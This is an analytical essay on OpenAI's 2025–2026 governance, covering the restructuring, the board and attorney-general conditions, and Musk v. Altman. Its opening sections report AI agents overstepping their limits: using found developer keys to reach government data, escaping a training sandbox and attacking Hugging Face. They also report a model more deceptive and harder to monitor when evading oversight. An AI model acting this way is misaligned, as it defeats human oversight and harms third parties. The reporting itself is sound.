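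### Astra, a second pause and a cancelled release

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in early September. Before its own staff could use the model, the company required an alignment evaluation that could block that use, according to its safety overview. The company also reported that Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than its predecessor.

Astra was worse in another respect. Developers can often spot signs that a model will misbehave by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. OpenAI called the decline serious but said that the model still struggled to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this. But it released a model with a weakness in one of the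 safeguards it had just made central to its safety plans, and there was no public threshold for how large a decline would have stopped the release.

On 25 September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI had disclosed several incidents from the summer hours earlier. Its agents had gone beyond their instructions while gathering information from federal websites. In one case they found developer keys and used them to reach Department of Education data, and in another they reposted Securities and Exchange Commission material elsewhere online. All the information was already public. Transluce, an AI evaluation organisation, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI did not confirm this.

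OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. In November it gave a different reason for the September pause, an agent's escape from a training sandbox. Both reasons may have contributed. The new controls announced in August had not prevented another escape.

Reuters reported days later that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

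The cancelled release is the best evidence that safety can still override commercial interests at OpenAI. The company had a finished product and strong competitors, but it gave up a launch because of how the model behaved. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published the standard in advance, along with the scores of both 6.1 and its replacement, so others could see how much had improved.

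### The November 2026 proposal

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that all leading laboratories accept limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they thought every such laboratory should make the same commitment. Their two principles were that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and that a laboratory would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

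OpenAI's leaders had already suggested in May 2023 that the main AI developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year. OpenAI also wrote then that the most powerful systems needed "strong public oversight", though it did not yet know how to let people decide the limits democratically.

What the 2026 version adds is a possible measure, perplexity, which OpenAI called its "closest approximation of model IQ". It measures how well a model predicts text. If p(i) is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next at position i, then over N words

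perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln p(i))

A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. If it always gave the correct word a one-in-two chance, its perplexity would be 2, so lower scores are better. Laboratories can calculate perplexity with little computation and use it to compare models on the same text.

It is less clear whether perplexity can support a limit on AI "relative to people". The score ranks models against one another, but it does not show when a model becomes too capable for people to supervise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's scores on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without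 making it better at predicting text.

OpenAI did not propose a first limit, though it thought the limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin noted that OpenAI also did not say who would check that laboratories complied or what would happen if they did not. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, concluded that OpenAI's two principles were a fancy way of saying there were no limits.

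That is a little harsh for an opening offer to competitors. OpenAI argues that a cautious laboratory needs shared rules to avoid being overtaken, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But it does not need its rivals' agreement to publish a first threshold for its own models, name an outside body to check it, and commit to stopping there until the others respond.

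## The restructuring of 2025 and its first year

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI's board announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business, a step Altman had suggested to Microsoft almost three years earlier. The capped-profit company would become a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would swap its financial interest for some of those shares, hire its own staff and pursue charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science".

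OpenAI (2024) gave its need for capital as the main reason for restructuring. In 2019 it had thought building AGI would cost about $10 billion. Large companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI, it said, and investors on that scale wanted conventional shares. Not For Private Gain quoted a court filing in which OpenAI disclosed that recent investors had insisted on terms that would let them escape some funding commitments, or take their money back with interest, if the company failed to simplify its capital structure.

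This explains why OpenAI wanted to remove the profit caps, but not why it wanted to remove the nonprofit from control, since a company can issue ordinary shares and still have a controlling owner. OpenAI gave little reason for the second change beyond its complaint that the board could not directly consider investors' interests.

### The Not For Private Gain letter

In April 2025, campaigners asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring. Ten former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates signed their open letter. The laureates were the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

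They mainly objected that no price could make up for the loss of control. The nonprofit's purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity, and controlling a leading AI company served that purpose better than any amount of money would. They compared this to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. The comparison suits OpenAI well because Altman had originally proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI".

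They also doubted that the nonprofit would be paid for what it gave up. OpenAI promised to create "one of the best resourced non-profits in history", but that wealth would come from the financial interest the nonprofit already had, and the plan assigned no value to its control of the company. Once the nonprofit gave up that control, the attorneys general would lose most of their power over the company, because they supervise charities. Only shareholders could sue the company's directors for neglecting the mission, and shareholders would usually want more profit.

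Altman had made some of the signatories' case himself in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission. He listed the nonprofit's control, its directors' duty to the mission, a majority of independent directors, the profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. The signatories asked what had changed in the 16 months between his testimony and OpenAI's decision that such safeguards were obstacles.

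OpenAI could answer that a nonprofit in control of a failing laboratory would have little influence on AGI. The signatories accepted that competitiveness might matter, but said the structure was meant to constrain OpenAI even when that put it at a disadvantage. Their most effective argument was the narrower one that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying its share structure required removing the nonprofit. Within three weeks, OpenAI decided that it could simplify the shares without doing so.

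### Why the nonprofit kept control

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would continue to control the business. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the directors had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. That account is believable because either attorney general could have sued, and a long case would have frightened investors.

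OpenAI's leaders may have had another reason to accept. Not For Private Gain cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. The power to appoint a company's directors protects its managers from outsiders if those who hold it are friendly to the managers.

OpenAI kept the other half of the December plan and would still replace the capped-profit structure with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not with many competitors. This argument is not very convincing, because if competition made enormous profits unlikely, the caps would rarely have cost investors anything, and investors would have had little reason to object.

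That month the letter's organisers, Not For Private Gain, said the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" but wanted far more detail.

### Who controls the company now

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares. Fortune (2025) valued Microsoft's 27% stake at about $135 billion. Both percentages have since fallen as the company issued more shares.

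| Shareholder | October 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.5% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23.3% |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | 54.2% |

The Foundation controls the company through special Class N shares, regardless of the size of its stake. These shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can replace them at any time.

Other shareholders can also remove directors, though OpenAI's web page about the structure does not mention this. The company's certificate of incorporation allows it by a two-thirds vote, but they may remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote, shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation would need the support of one of the two to reach two-thirds. Microsoft's vote would therefore be important if investors tried to remove a director for being too devoted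 to the mission, though the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

The Foundation's everyday authority is weaker than the old nonprofit's, which controlled the company's management and could put the mission ahead of profit in any decision. The company's board now runs the business and, except on safety and security, has to weigh shareholders' interests as well as the mission. The nonprofit also lost its special claim on AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to commercialise it. Under the October 2025 deal, those rights include AGI and run to 2032. In return, Microsoft gave up being OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

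### What the nonprofit would receive

Suppose the company eventually pays out $5 trillion in profits. Under the old structure, investors and employees would have kept everything up to their combined cap, which OpenAI's representative put at more than $250 billion, and the nonprofit would have received the rest. If the cap was exactly $250 billion, the nonprofit would have received $4.75 trillion. Under the new structure, with 26% of the shares, it would receive $1.3 trillion.

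If *P* is the total profit and *C* is the combined cap, the nonprofit's share was *P* − *C* under the old structure, or nothing when *P* was below *C*. It is now 0.26 × *P*. Later investors may have raised the combined cap considerably, so the table also shows a cap of $1 trillion.

| Total profits paid out | Old structure, $250 billion cap | Old structure, $1 trillion cap | New structure, 26% stake |
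|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $0 | $26 billion |
| $250 billion | $0 | $0 | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9.75 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The two structures pay the nonprofit the same amount when *P* = *C* / 0.74, which is about $338 billion with the lower cap and $1.35 trillion with the higher one. The new stake is better for the nonprofit below that point and worse above it. The example leaves out the roughly 2% stake the nonprofit reportedly had in the old company. It also assumes the Foundation keeps its 26%. At today's 22.5%, it would receive $1.125 trillion of the $5 trillion.

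The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. OpenAI says the Foundation would receive "significant additional equity" but has not disclosed how much. To match what the old structure would have paid on $5 trillion, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's stake to between 80% and 95% of the company, leaving other shareholders with very little.

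Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant could tempt the Foundation to favour speed over caution. The risk exists, but as OpenAI describes the terms, the warrant's payoff depends on the share price when it expires in about 2040. Delaying one model by a few months would hardly affect that price.

The exchange gave the nonprofit a stake that is worth something now, whereas its old right to excess profits might never have paid anything. OpenAI valued the stake at $130 billion, nearly a thousand times what donors had given by 2021. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the exchange. But OpenAI never published the old profit caps in full or the terms of the warrant, so outsiders cannot check whether the exchange was fair.

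On these figures, the nonprofit does better if OpenAI is an ordinary success, even a very large one, and much worse if AGI produces the extraordinary wealth the caps were designed for. In 2019 Altman imagined a successful OpenAI capturing all the future value in the universe, which he said was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

### The attorneys general's conditions

Bonta and Jennings did not formally approve the restructuring. They agreed not to object to it, in return for 20 commitments. The California Attorney General set out his terms in the MoU, and the Delaware Department of Justice published a similar list. Their main terms on the mission, safety and the boards are these:

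| Subject | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The company has the same mission as the nonprofit, which must approve any change in writing. | The company has the same mission and uses the Charter's principles to carry it out. |
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. | The same. |
| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the nonprofit and has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. | It belongs to the nonprofit, oversees safety practices and has the same power to halt a release. |
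| Committee chair | The chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not a director of the company but can attend its board meetings. | The same. |
| Separate directors | Within a year, "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair serves only on the nonprofit's board. | Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair, do not serve on the company's board. |

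("NFP" is the MoU's abbreviation for the nonprofit.)

Under the MoU, the company must also give the nonprofit the research, technology and staff time it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The company must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

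The rule on safety decisions is the strongest term, because it removes the usual duty to weigh profit where profit might do the most damage. However, Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. The committee's approval right is hard to assess because the MoU ties it to "current practice" and to a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published.

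Some of the other protections depend on the people they are meant to restrain. The company's board decides which of its directors count as independent. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it. The Foundation's control also lasts only as long as it keeps its Class N shares, and its board could give them up. The Foundation would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice of a change of control. The attorney general could then go to court, but the MoU gives him no veto.

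Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) that the concessions he had secured would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board tried to in November 2023 by dismissing Altman, but its failure supports Weissman's broader point.

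Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* said the conditions were, at least in theory, weaker than the old form of control. It added that OpenAI's scandals under the old structure showed how little corporate governance could do alone. Not For Private Gain's organisers still thought the restructuring went against OpenAI's mission, but they thought it was a substantial improvement on the December plan. They also thought the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more actively than before, because they now had specific terms to enforce and regular meetings.

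### Two separate directors out of eleven

When the restructuring took effect, the Foundation had eight directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said this would "avoid fragmented governance", and directors who sit on both boards know what the company is doing, which the board of 2023 often did not. But the Foundation's main power is to appoint and dismiss the company's directors, so seven of its eight directors would have been deciding whether to keep or dismiss themselves and one another.

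In July 2026 two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He had led OpenAI's alignment research and co-written its early safety papers. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Not For Private Gain had called for a new director with relevant expertise, and Christiano seems very well qualified.

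Christiano also kept a government role as a senior technical adviser at the federal centre that evaluates advanced AI models. He agreed to recuse himself there from all model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI. The recusal addresses the obvious conflict of interest, but the government loses his help with the work he knows best.

His appointment brought the Foundation to 11 directors, two of whom do not sit on the company's board. That met Delaware's condition seven weeks before the deadline. California's wording is less clear. The MoU calls for a "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI's web page says that a second Foundation director would "transition" to that role. Both phrasings suggest that an existing director would leave the company's board. None did, and the number of people on both boards rose from seven to nine. If "current" means anyone who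 is a director when the year ends, OpenAI complied.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published in October 2026, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The campaigners were probably EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations. They refer to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as their own, and the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced a letter that month in which the coalition asked him to revisit the deal.

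Their verdict on the boards is fair. Nine of the 11 directors owe duties to a business whose investors want returns, and the other two cannot outvote them. The two can still have influence through the Safety and Security Committee, where Kolter and Christiano both sit. The committee's power to stop a release does not depend on the company's board.

### Business with directors' other companies

Some directors and executives also own parts of companies that do business with OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists three main examples, drawing partly on documents from *Musk v. Altman*:

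- **Cerebras:** OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with this chip company about two months after the MoU. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own shares in it.
- **Helion:** Altman's stake in this nuclear fusion company is worth about $1.7 billion, and OpenAI has been in talks to buy power from it.
- **Sierra:** Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, is chief executive of this company, which is an OpenAI business partner.

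Altman's stakes in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion in total. The campaigners call this "a pattern of self-dealing". Their examples show large conflicts of interest, but they don't show that OpenAI paid too much or that anyone voted on a deal they stood to gain from. Altman and Brockman disclosed their interests and did not vote when OpenAI considered an earlier Helion deal.

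Still, a charity's directors should be able to show that such deals were fair, and OpenAI's arrangements make this harder. OpenAI lists both Taylor and D'Angelo as independent directors. That may satisfy the MoU, since the company's board decides who counts as independent, but a shareholding in a supplier with a $20 billion contract could affect a director's judgement. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look at Altman's dealings.

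### The Foundation's money and the delayed share offering

In March 2026, investors valued the company at $852 billion. At that price, the Foundation's 22.5% stake is worth about $192 billion, so on paper the Foundation is one of the richest charities in the world. It cannot easily spend this wealth, because nearly all of it is shares that do not trade on a stock exchange.

Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, committed the Foundation to spending $25 billion on curing diseases and on "AI resilience", which covers ways to reduce the risks of AI, but gave no timetable. Five months later, Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including on jobs and community programmes. This was far more than the nonprofit had ever spent in a year, but less than 1% of its $130 billion stake. American private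 foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets annually, which would be $6.5 billion on a stake of that size. The IRS had classed OpenAI's nonprofit as a public charity, which is exempt from that rule.

The first health programmes cover Alzheimer's disease, public medical data and deadly diseases that attract too little funding. They are run by Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the work on resilience, which includes biosecurity, children's safety and independent testing of AI models. Good independent tests may well find faults in OpenAI's products, so Zaremba has to fund work that could lower the value of the Foundation's shares, and perhaps of his own if he still has any.

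In March the Foundation was still looking for an executive director. Not For Private Gain had called for someone independent of the company and expert in overseeing AI safety, as a sign that the directors took their responsibilities seriously. It had also called for full-time staff for the Safety and Security Committee, because part-time directors could not supervise a company with thousands of employees alone.

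A public share offering would make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares and fund grants. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026. Days later, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company's treatment of users, children and user data. In September Altman said the offering would not happen until 2027. The delay also postpones the public prospectus, in which OpenAI would have to describe its governance and its significant deals with insiders.

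### Judging the first year

The campaigners' criticism of OpenAI's safety record is less careful than their criticism of its boards. They wrote that OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but it had dissolved two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024. They also wrote that the MoU requires the Foundation to staff and resource the Safety and Security Committee properly. The MoU contains no such requirement, although the Foundation can ask the company for the staff and support it reasonably needs. That omission is a weakness in Bonta's agreement, but OpenAI did not break a promise by failing to do something the agreement did not require.

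Bonta went further than the campaigners and sued OpenAI. His office had investigated after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported the lawsuit in November. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accuses both the Foundation and the company of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these claims.

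Attorney General Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, but the suit shows he is still willing to take OpenAI to court. He sued under California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, though, which he could have used against a company with no nonprofit parent. Naming the Foundation as a defendant does raise the question of what its safety committee knew, which matters more for nonprofit control than how many directors sit on each board.

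In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published Lévesque's comparison of OpenAI's structure with those of Google, an ordinary for-profit company, and Anthropic, a public benefit corporation combined with a trust meant to protect its mission. She concluded that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle conflicts in favour of money, because AI costs so much that each has to keep investors happy.

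If she is right, adding a third or fourth separate director to the Foundation's board would change little. Her conclusion is a bit too sweeping for OpenAI's first year, though. The company paused training twice and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, at some cost to its business. It is hard to credit the new structure with those decisions, because OpenAI attributed the cancellation to its own alignment standards and the public does not know what part the Foundation's committee played. Publishing minutes of the committee's decisions, even with sensitive details removed, would help settle this.

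OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to either assessment. More generally, it maintains that the restructuring preserved "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". When the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, it described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate and said its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". He had been on the board for less than three months by early December.

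## Musk v. Altman and what the court decided

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court on 5 August 2024. The complaint he filed that November contained 26 claims, some against Microsoft. In April 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers divided the case into two phases, the first on OpenAI's founding promises and the second mainly on competition law. Five first-phase claims survived her ruling of January 2026.

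| Claim | What Musk alleged | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI took gifts for a particular charitable purpose and used them for something else | Went to trial |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI kept a benefit from him that it would be unfair to keep | Went to trial |
| Fraud | Altman and Brockman made promises they did not intend to keep | Musk dropped it before trial |
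| Constructive fraud | OpenAI misled him while owing him a special duty of trust | Musk dropped it before trial |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | Microsoft knowingly helped OpenAI breach its duties | Went to trial |

The case centred on the charitable trust claim. Musk said he had given OpenAI roughly $38 million on two conditions, that it be open source and that it remain a nonprofit, and he sued to enforce those conditions. He had also tried to sue on the nonprofit's behalf, but the judge dismissed those claims because he had no standing, or legal right, to bring them.

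### The refused injunction

In November 2024 Musk asked the judge to block OpenAI's planned restructuring until the trial. She refused in March 2025, calling the existence of a charitable trust a "toss-up". To block a transaction before trial, a plaintiff normally has to show that they will probably win, so even odds are not enough.

But the judge let the trust claim continue and offered an early trial, which Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, accepted. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that he looked forward to a jury confirming that Altman had taken Musk's donations knowing they were for the public's benefit.

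Musk did not ask for another injunction when OpenAI revised its plan so that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI's lawyers later used this against him, writing that the attorneys general had approved the revised plan. That overstated the attorneys general's position, since they had only agreed not to object.

### The order of January 2026

OpenAI asked for judgment without a trial on all four claims against it. It argued that Musk had no right to enforce a charitable trust and that no such trust existed. The judge denied the request on 15 January 2026 in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

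She first considered whether a donor may sue to enforce a charitable trust. American courts often rely on the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of trust law written by legal scholars. The second edition, from 1959, said that a person who creates a charitable trust cannot sue to enforce it merely because they created it. The third edition, in a volume published in 2012, says they can. OpenAI argued that California had never adopted this change. The judge answered that California's courts had long followed the Restatement and now treated the third edition as an update of the second.

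The judge also relied on a 2005 California case about a donor who had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The donor accused the university of failing to appoint a qualified person, and the court let the suit go ahead. OpenAI pointed out that the UCLA agreement specified where the money would go if the university broke the terms. The judge replied that the money would have gone to another medical school, not back to the donor, so the donor's interest was similar to Musk's. The UCLA donor had written terms, though, and Musk acknowledged at trial that no contract set the terms of his gifts.

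The judge's reading of California law is reasonable, though a higher court could disagree. The 1964 California Supreme Court decision she cited mentioned donors only in passing.

The judge then turned to the Y Combinator charity and the donor-advised funds through which Musk had donated. OpenAI cited *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 federal appeal in which a donor complained that his fund charged excessive fees. The donor lost because the only right he might have kept was to advise where donations went, and the fees did not interfere with that right.

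Judge Gonzalez Rogers thought Musk's position was different because he was suing the charity that received the money, not the fund, and had used his right to advise the fund to send the money there. If giving through a fund ended a donor's interest, she wrote, a large number of charitable trusts would become much harder to enforce. That is a good practical argument, but the order does not fully explain how Musk's conditions applied to the money OpenAI received. He had given it to the funds unconditionally, and they owned it when they passed it to OpenAI.

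Finally, OpenAI argued that there was no trust because Musk had simply supported its general work. Under the Restatement, an outright gift to a charity for its general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose does. The judge held that a specific purpose can match what the charity already does. Her example was a gift to a hospital "to support medical research", which creates a trust even though research is a normal part of a hospital's work.

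The comparison is imperfect because a gift for research excludes some of a hospital's other activities, such as treating patients, while Musk's alleged conditions described OpenAI as a whole. Those conditions could still have restricted the directors, but only if he communicated them clearly. The wording would also matter, because OpenAI, Inc. has always been a nonprofit. A condition that it "remain a nonprofit" would help Musk only if it also limited what the nonprofit could do through a for-profit subsidiary.

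### What the order established

The judge declined to rule without a trial because a reasonable jury could find for Musk. She did not find that he had created a trust or that OpenAI had broken one. She wrote that there was a "genuine dispute" about whether Musk had attached his two conditions, and said much the same about whether he had relied on the founders' assurances and whether he had sued in time.

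The judge's answers to the legal questions have more weight. She decided that a donor in Musk's position may sue and that giving through intermediaries does not prevent it, and the trial did not change either ruling. Other judges do not have to follow her, but future donors can cite the order.

She also narrowed the case against Microsoft to the aiding and abetting claim, which required proof that Microsoft actually knew of a breach. Musk had a 2018 email in which Kevin Scott wondered whether donors knew of OpenAI's commercial plans. He also had notes of an October 2020 meeting at which Satya Nadella said Microsoft should "think through" Musk's perspective on "closed openai". Microsoft answered that nobody had told it of any duty to Musk, and that OpenAI had assured it in each contract that the deal broke no obligation to anyone else.

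This evidence was enough for a trial but not especially strong. Microsoft's executives could have expected Musk to be angry without believing he had a legal right to stop them.

### What Musk asked for

Musk changed his demands three weeks before the trial. OpenAI (2026) set out the history in a court filing on 10 April. The filing is hostile to Musk, but it quotes his own filings and his lawyers' statements in court.

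In January Musk had asked for more than $100 billion, which the nonprofit would pay to him personally. His expert, Paul Wazzan, calculated the amount by multiplying the value of the for-profit business by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he attributed to Musk's contributions. At $100 billion, Musk would have received more than 2,600 times what he gave, while OpenAI's first investors had accepted a limit of 100 times their investment.

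This demand undermined Musk's case because he accused the defendants of taking a charity's wealth while asking the court to transfer most of that wealth to him. OpenAI had valued the nonprofit's stake at only $130 billion.

On 7 April he filed a new list, in which he asked the court to:

- return all wrongful gains, including Microsoft's, to the nonprofit
- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman as officers
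- undo the October 2025 restructuring
- supervise OpenAI's future product releases, fundraising and corporate deals.

Toberoff told the Wall Street Journal that Musk was "not seeking a single dollar for himself" and that returning assets to the charity had always been the essence of the complaint. The second statement is hard to believe, because at a hearing on 13 March the judge had asked whether Musk wanted the same remedy on all four claims, meaning the payment Wazzan had calculated, and his lawyer answered, "Correct, Your Honor."

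The new demands suited a charitable trust claim much better, but OpenAI argued that Musk was again suing on the nonprofit's behalf, which the judge had already ruled he could not do. OpenAI also cited a California law under which only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's director, and Musk was none of these.

On 24 April the judge let Musk drop his fraud claims to "streamline" the case. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) put the sum he was seeking for OpenAI's charitable arm at up to $134 billion, though later reports gave $150 billion. Without the fraud claims, the jurors no longer had to decide whether Altman and Brockman had lied to Musk in 2017, but they still heard a great deal about it.

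Two days before the trial, Musk contacted OpenAI's founders about a settlement, according to The Ringer (2026). When Brockman turned him down, Musk replied that he and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week.

### What Altman told Musk about the company

The time limit for each claim depended on when Musk knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrongdoing. He had three years to sue on the trust claim, so he would be too late if he had discovered the alleged breach before August 2021. Under the judge's January order, he had only two years to sue for unjust enrichment, so the cutoff for that claim was August 2022. Musk said he didn't understand what was happening until 2023, when OpenAI announced Microsoft's $10 billion investment.

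On 31 August 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the terms for OpenAI LP. On 6 March 2019 he sent a draft of the public announcement and told Musk that the company had raised its first round of investment. Musk replied to neither message. But when the news came out on 11 March, he asked Altman to be "explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm". He therefore knew about the for-profit arm more than five years before he sued.

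Microsoft's first investment became public in July 2019. In September 2020, the month of his last payment, Musk complained on Twitter that OpenAI was no longer open and was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

Altman left out important facts, though. The judge found no evidence that he had given Musk the details of the profit cap or told him that the nonprofit had transferred "substantially all" of its assets to the company. His statement that investors "should never expect a profit" also made the company sound more charitable than it was.

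These omissions are Musk's best argument that he sued in time, because someone could accept a small for-profit arm and still object if it took over nearly everything. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and concealed how much. But the three-year period for suing can start once a person knows enough to suspect a wrong and investigate, even if they don't know every detail. Musk said his gifts depended on OpenAI staying open and nonprofit, and by September 2020 he was publicly complaining that it was closed and under a company's control.

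### Each side's case at trial

Jury selection began on 27 April in Oakland, California. The nine jurors were advisory. They would recommend whether to find OpenAI and Microsoft liable, and the judge would decide liability and any remedies.

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that OpenAI had treated the nonprofit like a "shell" after 2019, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026). He said that after the 2023 Microsoft deal, OpenAI abandoned its commitments to safety and open source and "enriched investors and insiders".

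Molo had strong documents. The certificate of incorporation barred private gain, OpenAI's own representative had confirmed the transfer of staff and technology, and Altman's 2022 plan aimed to remove the nonprofit from formal control. The 2017 emails and Brockman's notes also showed that the founders had reassured Musk while some of them wanted a for-profit. These documents make a serious case that OpenAI's leaders neglected the nonprofit's interests, but they are weaker evidence that Musk's gifts came with conditions, because none of them states any.

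OpenAI concentrated on that gap. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk gave his money without conditions, so he did "not have a charitable trust to enforce". OpenAI could also show that Musk had pursued a for-profit himself in 2017, had seen the terms of the 2018 plan, and had sued only after starting a competitor. In February 2025, during the suit, he offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI rejected the offer. His motives gave jurors a reason to doubt his explanation for waiting to sue, though they do not affect whether OpenAI broke a trust.

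On timing, Musk described three phases in which he came to realise what had happened. The Ringer reported that OpenAI's lawyers countered with his old tweets and emails and the term sheet.

The transfer of staff and technology was the strongest evidence for Musk's main claim, but it was also some of the oldest. That made the time limit a particular problem for him, because he had to explain why he had waited until 2024 to sue over earlier events. His own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, had said before trial that he was concerned about "earlier" restructurings, not the one in 2025.

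In closing arguments, both sides asked the jury to decide whom to believe. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), Molo said the defendants "cannot win" if the jury did not trust Altman. Eddy called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates".

Both sides exaggerated. Some of the documents, such as the 2017 emails, supported Musk. The defendants could win even if the jurors distrusted everything Altman said, because Musk's own messages showed much of what he had known. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, argued that the dispute had little to do with the company.

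### The verdict of 18 May 2026

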